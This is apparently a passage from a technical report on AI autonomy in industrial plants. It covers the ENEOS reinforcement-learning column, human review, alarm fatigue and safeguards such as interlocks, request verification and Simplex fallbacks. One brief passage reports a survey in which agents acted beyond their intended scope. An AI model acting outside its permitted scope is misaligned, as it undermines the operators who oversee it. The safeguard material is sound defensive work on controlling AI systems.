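The strongest field case for letting a system act without asking comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and uses a distillation column to separate the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control could not handle sudden changes in the weather.

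The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the project began in August 2020, and to ENEOS Materials from April 2022. Its partner was Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems and co-developed the reinforcement-learning method. They handed over control in stages:

- The AI learned on a simulator of the plant.
- Engineers compared its behaviour with past operating data, then with live data, and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions.
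- For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
- The AI then set the valves itself within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off.

The first closed-loop trial ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports 35 days (840 hours) of continuous control, during which products met the required standards. An ENEOS manager said that nobody had to take over by hand, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

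ENEOS formally adopted the system after nearly a year of testing, during which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system maintained the liquid level in this column with 40% less steam than manual control. Control Global reports that it has now been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

All these results come from ENEOS, JSR and Yokogawa, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. The companies do not describe how they matched the periods of manual and AI control for weather or output, so the 40% is less certain than the fact that the system kept running. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after maintenance work changed the plant, but Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says a new, more stable version started after the shutdown. If engineers had to adjust the model,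 the case is weaker evidence that such a system can handle change by itself.

During the 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had the power to stop it but were unsure when to do so.

The case fits the four premises well. Approval every 15 minutes would mean 96 decisions a day, so the burden would be constant attention rather than a stopped line. The AI could adjust both valves together, which staff say a person can't do. It worked within 5% of the target level, and the ordinary control system could take over at any time. Alarms, interlocks and operators also monitored the process, so recognising trouble didn't depend on the AI alone.

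A factory that reschedules jobs differs from the Yokkaichi column on each premise. The column makes one product continuously, and sensors show the effect of a valve change soon enough for the next adjustment to correct it. A scheduling error may not show until hours later, when material is beside the wrong machine. The AI at Yokkaichi chose settings for two valves, whereas a scheduler chooses among a huge number of possible job sequences and has to cope with new products, absent technicians and false alarms. The column returns to its normal control system when the AI is switched off, but switching off a scheduler doesn't move job A back to M1.

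ENEOS also picked the column because it suited the method. It had useful data, a clear objective and operators who often had to intervene. Staff want to extend the system to the plant's polymerisation process but expect that to be difficult. One success on a column chosen for its suitability shows that closed-loop AI can work in production, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

### What nine cyber agencies advise

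Official advice published in December 2025 is more cautious. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote it with seven other agencies from six countries. It covers operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop".

Their main reasons are safety and timing. Problems in a system that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice them, and AI may respond too slowly for some control tasks. They add that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, that models become less accurate as a process changes, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

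A model's slowness is a good reason to keep it out of a fast control loop, but waiting for a person's approval would be even slower. The alternative to AI for such tasks is usually conventional automation.

The advice is voluntary and meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as dams, water treatment and power supply. Many factories are outside that scope, partly because their failures tend to do less harm. An error in a water plant can harm a whole town, so L in the decision rule is far larger than for a late batch of furniture. The agencies give no failure rates for AI in control systems, so we can't get a value for p from their advice.

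It is also unclear whether "active control" includes rescheduling. A scheduler affects the machines only indirectly, by setting the order of jobs. The guidance places manufacturing execution systems among the operational layers, and its examples for those layers are predicting maintenance needs and advising operators. An agent that calls machine functions directly, like those in the Siemens and Munich experiment, is much closer to what the agencies warn about.

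The ENEOS project did most of what the guidance recommends, including staged tests, limits and a way back to conventional control. But after six months, ENEOS stopped asking operators to approve each setting. The word "limit" in the guidance allows this, so the two sources differ more on how readily a plant should let AI act alone than on whether it ever may.

### A thin record of incidents

Public records appear to contain no clear case of an AI fault detector or scheduler that acted alone on a production line and caused harm. The manufacturing entries in the public AI Incident Database are mostly robot accidents and automation problems.

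According to the AI Incident Database's well-known entry *Robot kills worker at German Volkswagen plant*, no AI was linked to the robot, and Volkswagen blamed human error. The database's entry *Manufacturing Robot Failure Caused Factory Worker's Death in India* gives a sensor problem as the reported cause. *A Robot at a Tesla Factory in Texas Allegedly Injured an Engineer*, also in the database, concerns a robot that handled car parts. Another entry, *Poor Performance of Tesla Factory Robots*, describes a production shortfall of 500 cars a week, again without a wrong decision by a detector or scheduler.

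Ford's quality problems come closer, but the record is inconsistent. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, links the company's AI systems to 94 recalls and to safety incidents. The monitor classed seven of the 11 news reports it lists as describing an AI incident and the other four as only giving background. One of those four says there is no sign that Ford's AI inspection tools caused harm.

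AI agents that exceed their instructions seem common outside factories. In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). This figure covers business software in general, not production lines specifically.

The lack of reported failures in factories is weak evidence that AI rescheduling is safe. Few plants are known to run it in closed loop, and companies have little reason to publish reports of a bad shift. A plan that wastes two hours also usually doesn't lead to an investigation, as an injury caused by a robot would.

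A plant can build its own record during advisory operation by logging every proposal and checking whether it was right. By the same calculation used for false alarms, 149 correct proposals in a row show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 2%, if the proposals are independent and typical of future work. A plant that reschedules three times a day would need 50 days to collect them. Showing an error rate of at most 0.1% would require 2,995 correct proposals in a row. That would take more than two and a half years, and the process would probably have changed by then.

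## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Whether a review pays depends partly on the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action. That chance varies with the conditions of the review. A reviewer needs four things:

- enough time to check the proposal
- information that the AI lacks, or an independent way to check its output
- the authority to refuse
- enough recent practice to tell a good plan from a bad one

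The guidance page *Why is alarm management an issue?* from HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, sets similar requirements for alarms. Each alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out.

### Approving in 30 seconds or reviewing at the end of the day

If the software proposes moving job A from M1 to M3, 30 seconds may be enough for an operator to decide whether to approve it, because the operator only has to know whether M3 is free and whether somebody can set it up. But in the SLAB simulations, the learned policy made about 400 changes after one short breakdown. At five seconds per change, an operator would need 33 minutes to read them all, and would get through only six in 30 seconds.

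An operator's review adds little unless the operator knows something that isn't in the software's data, such as that the set-up technician has gone home. People can miss problems too. *The Fifth Column* (2026) describes one of the world's largest manufacturers, where dozens of planners worked with spreadsheets and manual overrides. Their plans seemed feasible only because nobody saw all the constraints at once.

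The operator may have the authority to refuse but feel unable to use it. While a line stands still, every minute spent on a second opinion visibly delays production, whereas people may never trace a late order back to a bad schedule. Accountability can also lead people to reject an algorithm's advice. *Algorithm Augmented Work*, a study of knowledge workers, found that the most experienced were best able to complement an algorithm but still rejected its advice, because they felt more accountable for the possible consequences of accepting it.

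A planner who reviews the day's changes afterwards works under different conditions.

| Condition | Operator with 30 seconds | Planner at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough for one move, not for 400 changes | An hour or more, with no line waiting |
| Information | Current knowledge of the shop floor | Actual repair times, inspection results and finishing times |
| Authority | Can stop the change, at the cost of a delay | Can't undo finished work, but can change the software's rules |
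| Practice | Fades if the software makes nearly all the plans | Comes partly from comparing plans with results |

The planner is better placed than the operator to find repeated errors, such as a job that moves back and forth between two machines or greasing that the software keeps postponing, because an operator who sees one proposal at a time may find each one reasonable. But the planner can't recover a scrapped part, so a plant needs to review irreversible actions beforehand, though it can review minor, frequent ones afterwards.

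### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue sets in when people receive so many alarms, or so many false ones, that they stop checking them properly. Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with it for decades. They use the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682 and the guide EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition (*Alarm Systems*, 2024). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws on all three, and the table gives its limits for one operator's console.

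| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms per ten minutes in normal running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target of one alarm every ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, act and see the reading recover.

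These limits come more from experience than from experiments. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three documents treat 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over a long period, and their targets are based largely on what the companies on the committees had found in practice. The IChemE centre wrote its table for large process plants with a central control room and advises other industries to adjust it, so a factory can use it as a starting point.

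A hundred three-sigma control charts, each read once a minute, produce about 16 false alarms an hour, which is above the limit of 12. The image detector that checks 10,000 parts a day meets the target because it raises about 109 alarms a day, or fewer than one every ten minutes. But about ten in eleven of those alarms are false, and checking all 109 at ten minutes each would take 18 hours of work a day. Staff can therefore learn to expect false alarms even when a plant stays within the recommended rate.

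Many process plants have missed the target. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) covers 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. In normal operation, about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, another quarter averaged one or two, and the remaining 40% or so averaged more than two.

The alarm rate rises sharply when something goes wrong. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* reports that several hundred alarms often arrive in the first ten minutes after an upset, and that operators then acknowledge them without looking. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes an Esso incident in which investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift.

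The best-known case is the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. Yokogawa's *Too Much Information* quotes the official investigation, which found that two operators had to handle 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes, or one every 2.3 seconds. At times that morning they were "doing nothing but acknowledging alarms". The investigation also blamed poor display design and a failure to follow procedures. All these cases involve conventional alarms, so they show how people respond to overload but not how often AI detectors cause it.

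British guidance for hazardous sites gives a rough upper limit on how reliable a plant should expect people to be. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* distinguishes alarms that, together with the operator's response, reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten from alarms that reduce it further. A factor of ten means the alarm and the response together fail one time in ten. A site that claims a larger reduction must treat the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented system. A catch rate of 90% is therefore a demanding standard even for an alarm with one defined response, and judging a new schedule is harder.

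### Ranking alarms at EDF

*From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, September 2026) describes TAMIS, a system at the French electricity producer EDF that reduces overload by ranking alarms. TAMIS monitors electricity production rather than a factory. EDF forecasts the next day's operation of its power plants and storage in half-hour steps, and has far too many forecasts for experts to check by hand.

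TAMIS compares each forecast with about three years of history. One detector measures how rare the new values are, and another measures how far they go beyond past extremes. A third model, trained on days that experts had labelled, combines the two scores. Experts receive a daily email with only the highest-ranked cases.

On the largest set of labelled days, TAMIS scored 0.84 for the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every catch rate. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.05. TAMIS scored 0.59 on a separate hydraulic dataset and 0.56 on a thermal one. Most of its false alarms came from conditions unlike those it had learned.

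Before TAMIS, the main problem was the volume of alarms. Vautier and colleagues report that TAMIS significantly reduced alert fatigue, and experts told them that the daily report made the most serious cases easier to pick out. The paper gives no alarm counts or response times from before and after its introduction, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Experts review only the cases ranked high enough to appear in the report, and their verdicts become training data for later versions. An anomaly below the cut-off gets no label, so the next version may miss it again. Adding a few randomly chosen low-ranked cases to each report would reveal some of these anomalies. A daily email is more useful to the planner at the end of the day than to an operator beside a stopped line.

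### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Overreliance means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, rejecting correct output, can do as much harm. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) measured both errors among 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland.

Each worker judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw a reference image and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI suspected a defect. Both groups took about five seconds per image. The last row of the table is calculated from the published rates.

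| | AI alone | Workers with the score | Workers with the score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards caught | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong AI judgements overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct AI judgements overruled | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Errors in 200 images | 5 | About 13 | About 3 |

Workers who saw only the AI's score corrected about four of its five errors but overruled about 13 of its 195 correct judgements, so the results were worse than using the AI alone. Workers with the heatmap could quickly check the AI by looking at the marked spot on the board, and about three-quarters of them did better than the AI.

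The rate at which workers overruled wrong judgements was calculated from only five images per worker. Defects were also more common in the study than in normal work, where reviewers might expect fewer and miss more. The researchers excluded two of the original 56 participants because they had approved every product, but a plant can't exclude such reviewers from its results unless it knows who they are.

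Explanations don't always help people catch errors. In a parallel experiment with 113 radiologists, heatmaps improved overall accuracy, but radiologists who saw them overruled 51% of the AI's wrong judgements, while those who saw only the score overruled 58%. A marked area may have made some wrong judgements more convincing. A new schedule is harder to check than a circuit board. The software can list each moved job with a reason and a predicted gain, but the experiment didn't test whether such a list would work as well as a heatmap.

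Time pressure makes overreliance more likely. *Marrying math and mind* (Azani, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people work with planning systems, cites an experiment by Jung and Seiter in which people under time pressure had less confidence in their own choices and accepted more of an algorithm's suggestions. The operator with 30 seconds is in that position. In another experiment the review cites, people were less willing to accept forecasts when a chart showed the forecasts' uncertainty. Showing a range for the repair time could therefore make operators more careful, but it could also make them reject good plans.

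### How often overrides help

Most studies of whether overrides help come from purchasing, warehouses and retail, and little of the field evidence comes from factory schedules. Azani and colleagues found more than 59,000 publications on production planning but only 24 papers on how people and planning systems work together.

*An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (Fransoo and Wiers, 2008) compared planners' decisions with the recommendations of a system whose model represented the plant adequately. The planners largely ignored the recommendations, especially when the problem was complex. How often planners disagree with a system doesn't show whether their decisions or its recommendations were right.

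*Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023) reports that planners at a manufacturer of materials-handling equipment adjusted 3.5% of an AI system's purchasing recommendations. The researchers then used a model to select the orders that a planner was most likely to improve. Planners adjusted 5.9% of those, and 47% of the adjustments were improvements. At those rates, planners reviewing 10,000 selected orders would change about 590 and improve about 277.

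Packers at Alibaba's warehouses departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages, according to Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*. On average, this slowed packing. When packers changed the box, they chose a larger one about three-quarters of the time. But the algorithm didn't account for items that fold or compress, so packers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended, as *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) notes.

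Sun and colleagues used the overrides to improve the algorithm. Their version predicted when a packer would switch to a larger box and changed its instructions in advance. In a randomised trial, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, and packing time fell by 4.5%. A factory could use its overrides in the same way. If planners keep refusing to send work to M3 in the evening, the model probably lacks the set-up technician's hours.

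Results from retail are also mixed. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* cites a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants' overrides of demand forecasts did harm on average. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises a study of another large retailer, where overrides helped when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain, but could do harm when stakeholders put pressure on managers. Both findings fit the conditions for effective review, in which people know something the model doesn't and are free to act on it.

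Many of the employees' overrides in the factory case that Grumbach and Görlitz cite may have been right, because the software updated its plan only once a day. A high override rate can therefore result from poor software as easily as from staff who resist using it.

Asking reviewers to explain their overrides can reduce poor ones. Azani and colleagues describe an experiment by Goodwin in which forecasters relied more on a statistical forecast if they had to say why they wanted to change it. Written reasons would also give a factory a record of missing constraints. But a hurried operator may accept a bad plan to avoid writing one.

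### Losing the skill to judge

Blaettchen and Sinchaisri, in *Designing Algorithmic Advice for Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, argue that a tool can improve results in the short run while reducing the practice that builds skill, so that people do worse when the tool fails or needs real oversight. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes research in which people who relied too much on AI learned less about the subject. Neither source includes measurements of planners or machine operators, and direct evidence from factories is scarce.

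Planners get less practice when software does part of their work. A planner who makes three new plans a day makes about 750 in a year of 250 working days. If software makes 84% of them, the planner makes 120. If the software handles the routine cases, those 120 are also the hardest, and the planner has fewer ordinary ones to compare them with. At the Yokkaichi plant, operators now seldom need to adjust the valves, but they must still be able to whenever somebody switches the AI off.

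One remedy is for planners to draw up their own plan for some disruptions before they see the software's. This keeps them in practice, and comparing the makespans of their plans and the software's over several months would show whether the planners are still good enough to review the software. The exercise takes planning time, so it suits disruptions that leave an hour to decide.

### Matching review to risk and novelty

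If people have to approve everything, they may stop reading what they approve. Panigrahi argues that this is why adding checkpoints eventually makes a plant less safe. He instead proposes sorting the software's actions into three zones. The software proceeds with low-risk actions that it has often carried out successfully, pauses for a quick confirmation when risk or novelty is moderate, and escalates the rest for a full review before acting.

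In the small plant, the software could move A to M3 by itself if M3 is idle and has made A many times. It could pause if the move needs an hour of set-up, and escalate if M3 has never made A or the plan would scrap a part. Novelty is harder to judge. A detector that flags healthy new products as faults doesn't measure it reliably, so a plant could instead use records such as how often the product has run on that machine.

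Panigrahi gives no results from a plant that uses the three zones. The purchasing study provides better evidence that a company can choose what people review. Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, used four years of order data to predict which recommendations a planner would improve. Their method automated about 84% of recommendations and kept three times more of the planners' improvements than automating at random.

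Automating 84% at random would keep about 16% of the improvements. Three times as many is about half, so the company would lose roughly half of the planners' improvements in return for reviewing only one order in six. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs, which Imdahl's slides divide into three. Let V be the value of an improvement, W the average loss when a review brings none, and K the cost of the planner's time. If u is the chance that the planner improves the decision, review pays when

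u × V > (1 − u) × W + K, so u > (W + K) / (V + W)

With W = $10 and K = $5, the threshold is 7% if an improvement is worth $200 and 1.5% if it is worth $1,000. Planners improved about 2.8% of the orders that the model selected (47% of 5.9%), so an average selected order would be worth reviewing at $1,000 but not at $200.

To set such thresholds for rescheduling, a plant has to measure several things for each type of action:

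- how often the software's proposal is wrong
- what a wrong action costs and whether staff can undo it
- how long a review takes and what has to wait for it
- how many errors reviewers catch and how many good proposals they reject

The first of these becomes harder to measure once the software acts alone, because nobody checks the result. Imdahl and colleagues warn that automation can deprive their model of the planners' decisions it needs for retraining, so they included the value of learning in the threshold. A plant can also have a planner check a random sample of the automatic moves. If the planner checks five of 100 moves a day, the plant has 150 checked moves after 30 days. If all 150 were right, that is enough to show an error rate of at most 2%.

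Panigrahi suggests tracking how often the software escalates cases, how long people take to resolve them, and whether the cases it marks as uncertain are the ones that need correcting. The third measure is the most informative. A very short resolution time may mean that people are approving cases without reading them, or that the cases are easy. He also wants production managers to be responsible for the thresholds, because suppliers and IT departments don't know what a missed fault or a needless stop costs on a particular line.

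### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To measure how many errors a reviewer catches, a plant can insert proposals it knows are wrong, such as a job on a machine that is open for servicing, and count how many the reviewer rejects. Real errors are too rare, and too often unnoticed, for the plant to measure this from them. In the Siemens inspection experiment, the researchers similarly knew the right answer for every image, so its design could reveal within a single session that a reviewer was approving everything.

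A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the interval runs from 50% to 70%. This uncertainty affects the choice of what to review. In the earlier example with a $1,000 delay, review was worthwhile for losses above about $83,000 at a catch rate of 60%. The threshold is $139,000 at a catch rate of 36% and $62,000 at 81%.

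Twenty tests are enough to reveal a large change. If a team catches 16 of 20 in one month and 8 of 20 in a later month, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The plant can then check whether the number of proposals has grown, the screen has changed or reviewers have come to trust the software more.

The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones and should appear at unpredictable times. If they are too obvious, the measured catch rate will be too high. If they are too frequent, reviewers will expect them and check more carefully than usual. In the Siemens experiment 14% of the boards were defective, whereas a reviewer who checks 50 proposals a day, one of them planted, would face a rate of 2%. At that rate, 100 tests take 100 working days. The software also has to keep every planted proposal out of the MES, so that approving one doesn't send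 a job to a machine with its covers off.

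## Technical limits on what the system can do

Human reviewers catch only some errors. Technical limits apply to every action, even when nobody is watching, but each limit protects against only some of the things that can go wrong. The table lists the main safeguards for software that can change machine settings or move jobs between machines.

| Safeguard | What it checks | Where it runs | What it misses |
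|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask | Whether a move is possible according to current records | Scheduling software | Harmful moves that are possible, and errors in the records |
| Fixed limits and interlocks | Temperatures, guards and other signals on one machine | PLC or the machine's own control software | The order of jobs and the quality of the product |
| One-way data link | Nothing, but it blocks all commands | Network between the plant and the AI | Commands that arrive by another route |
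| Verification of requests | Who is asking, whether the plant is ready and whether new values are in range | Gateway to the control system | Bad requests that no rule describes |
| Rate limit | How fast a setting changes or how often jobs move | Control system or MES | A slow change to a wrong value |
| Simplex design | Whether the process is close to a limit | Monitor and backup controller outside the AI | Harm that the monitor does not measure |
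| Test in a digital twin | The predicted result of a plan | Simulation server | Anything the simulation leaves out or has wrong |
| Logging, rollback and fallback | Nothing in advance | All levels | Damage that has already happened |

### Removing actions before the AI chooses

While M1 is broken, a mask sets the probability of "A on M1" to zero before the policy chooses. Lassoued and colleagues describe two weaker methods. One penalises impossible actions during training, which needs delicate tuning and works badly when there are many actions. The other discards an impossible action after the policy has picked it, which works only when there are few actions. Shielding also acts after the choice, but *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) explains that it corrects the action only if the action breaks a stated rule.

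Designers usually supply the mask from outside, so the policy never learns which actions are possible. If the MES wrongly lists M3 as idle, the mask allows "A on M3", and the policy has not been trained to avoid it.

A mask can also impose rules of thumb. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) tests four masks in a paint shop where products wait in lanes. The first removes only impossible actions, such as storing a product in a full lane. The others also remove possible actions, for example by allowing storage in only one lane, so a poor rule of thumb could remove the best move. According to the paper, masking does not solve the scheduling problem, because the policy still has to choose among the remaining actions.

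### Limits the AI cannot alter

An interlock in M3's PLC can stop the spindle from starting while its guard is open, even if the scheduler, the mask and the MES are all wrong. But the PLC has no data on the rest of the plan, so it can't prevent M3 from running the wrong job.

Two laboratories have placed limits of this kind on language-model agents. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote the recipes for a machine that makes X-ray mirrors from alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. Claude Opus 5 wrote the first recipe that ran in the machine, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the later ones.

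The agent reached the machine through 17 software tools, and its access key determined which of them it could use. The machine's control software checked the key again at every command and applied the same interlocks to the agent as to human operators. The agent could read the state of the vacuum system but not command it, because a PLC ran it. The agent therefore could not have gained more power over the machine by ignoring its instructions.

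*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a physics experiment that traps ions. No command reaches the equipment without an authorisation tied to the command's exact contents. Software grants it after simulating the AI agent's program and comparing every operation with the limits for that device, and an operator grants it for sensitive actions. If a device has no limits on file, the software blocks the command and asks a person. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms, so it could not switch the oven on even if a check failed.

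Once a program has passed, the software approves identical copies without simulating them again. If the operators later tighten a limit, the old approval stays valid until somebody cancels it. A factory that stores approved plans would face the same problem, so it should cancel them whenever it changes a limit.

Neither laboratory is a production line. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software used in the mirror experiment. Penkov and colleagues say that nobody has deliberately tried to break through their limits.

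### Verifying requests to the control system

NAMUR, an association for automation in the process industry, has proposed a standard way for chemical plants to let outside software suggest changes without giving it direct control. NAMUR's *NE 175 is newly published* (2020) describes a second channel that carries data out of the plant without affecting the automation system. NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021) adds a security gateway to keep this channel from endangering the core controls.

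A data diode lets readings reach the AI but stops commands from returning through the same channel. If the AI has no other way to send commands, it can only advise. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* summarises the rules for a separate return route, on which every request must pass a fixed series of checks.

In *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) built all six steps on one industrial computer and tested them on a laboratory plant.

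| Step | Question | What the test system rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authentication and authorisation | Who is asking, and may they? | An unknown user, and an operator without permission |
| 2. Request verification | Is the request complete? | A request with no description |
| 3. Mapping | Which control values would change? | A change for which no rule existed |
| 4. Propagation | Which request is next in the queue? | Nothing; the queue was empty in this test |
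| 5. Acceptance | Is the plant ready? | A change while a required person was absent |
| 6. Mapping verification | Are the new values plausible? | A value outside the allowed range |

The system accepted a valid request to run a stirrer at 700 revolutions per minute. When a request changes several values, the system makes all the changes or none. For a rescheduler, this rule would prevent the MES from moving A to M3 while leaving M2's queue in the old order.

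The researchers entered the eight test cases by hand and wrote the rules that the bad requests broke. The tests show that those rules work, but not how many harmful requests would satisfy all of them. Zhao and colleagues say that industry has not yet fully implemented the scheme, although ABB and Emerson have proprietary versions. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *Call for Experts* (2025) invited applications until January 2026 for a new working group on the scheme.

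A good rule checks both whether the new value is allowed and what the change would do to the plant. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) uses a water tank as an example. "Closed" is always an allowed position for the inlet valve, but closing it can leave the tank short of water. The system therefore refuses a request to close the valve if the water level is below the midpoint of its upper and lower limits, which is 50 cm for limits of 20 and 80 cm. A similar rule for the small plant could block a request to take M1 out of service while M3 is unavailable, unless M1's own PLC reports a fault.

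### Limiting the rate of change

NAMUR also has a recommendation, NE 194, for outside software that sends settings directly to a control system. It includes limits on each value and on how fast the value changes. If the software may raise an oven's temperature by only 1°C a minute, a wrong instruction to raise it by 20°C takes 20 minutes to carry out. This rate limit gives staff time to notice the error, but if nobody does, the oven still reaches the wrong temperature.

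For a scheduler, the equivalent is a cap on automatic moves. False alarms can use up the permitted moves before a real fault occurs. Suppose the software may make five moves per shift and moves a job after every alarm. At a precision of 9%, there is a 0.91⁵ = 62% chance that all five moves respond to false alarms. The software would then have to ask a person before responding to the next alarm, even if the fault was real and urgent. Separate caps for each machine would at least stop one faulty detector from using up the moves for the whole plant.

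### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design lets a plant use a controller that nobody can fully verify. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed it because plants were afraid to change working software (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). In one of their examples, a line manager refused a proven improvement because the last change to the PLC code had stopped the whole process.

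*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this architecture to AI. A high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, runs the process. A monitor measures how close the process is to a dangerous state and, if it gets too close, switches control to a simple, trusted controller, which may do no more than slow or stop the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the reason for using such a design, which is that complete verification of realistic learned systems is still not possible.

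The monitor has to switch early enough for the trusted controller to succeed. Let L be the limit, r the fastest possible rise, d the time the trusted controller needs to stop the rise and T the time between checks. The monitor should switch at

L − r(d + T)

Suppose M1's bearing must stay below 90°C and can warm by 2°C a minute. The trusted controller needs three minutes to stop the rise, and the monitor checks once a minute, so the monitor should switch control from the AI to the trusted controller at 90 − 2 × (3 + 1) = 82°C. If the trusted controller needed eight minutes, the monitor would have to switch at 72°C, taking control away from the AI during many harmless warm spells.

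A weak backup therefore restricts the AI more than a strong one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots with a system that switches between several trusted controllers depending on conditions. The system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults.

The same principle works for schedules, which have no temperature to monitor, if checking a plan is easier than making one. Sha (2008) gives the example of sorting a list. An unverified program sorts the list, a simple check tests the result, and a slow but proven program takes over if the check fails. The final list is always correct, however bad the unverified program is.

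A scheduler can also use right-shift rescheduling, which delays everything, as a proven fallback. Simple software accepts the AI's plan only if it breaks no constraint and finishes no later than the right-shift would. For the three-hour breakdown of M1, it accepts moving A, because the plan takes 11 hours and the right-shift takes 13. For a half-hour repair when M3 needs an hour of set-up, it rejects the move, because the plan takes 11 hours and the right-shift takes 10.5. The schedule then never finishes later than a right-shift would, provided that the repair time and the other data are correct.

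### The fault-recovery study

*From Detection to Action*, a June 2026 study from Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, combines several of these safeguards. Its system works in a loop:

1. Conventional monitoring software detects a fault and identifies its type.
2. A language model reads a database of the plant's equipment and permitted operating states, and chooses a state to move to.
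3. A second call to the model chooses the pumps, valves or settings needed to get there.
4. A digital twin simulates these actions with the fault present.
5. Fixed rules check the result for interlocks, operating limits, recovery time and how fast the equipment has to move.
6. If a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. If no plan passes in time, a safety system takes over.

The researchers tested the system on two simulated plants. One was a mixing unit with four tanks and two pumps, modelled on laboratory equipment in Hamburg. The other was a chemical reactor with automatic control of temperature, level and inflow. They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models. The table shows how many of the ten runs succeeded.

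| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit: clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck almost closed | 10 | 4 |

For the mixing unit, the paper reports that the newer model succeeded in all 60 runs and the older one in 51 of 60. The itemised faults account for only 50 runs per model. The other ten may be the fault-free trials that the researchers also ran. If so, the older model recovered from 41 of 50 faults, or 82%.

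The model's nine failures had two causes. With the weakened pump, the model switched on everything it needed but often the main pump as well. With the faulty sensor, it chose to bypass part of the plant although the normal route still worked, and the next step carried out that wrong plan without error.

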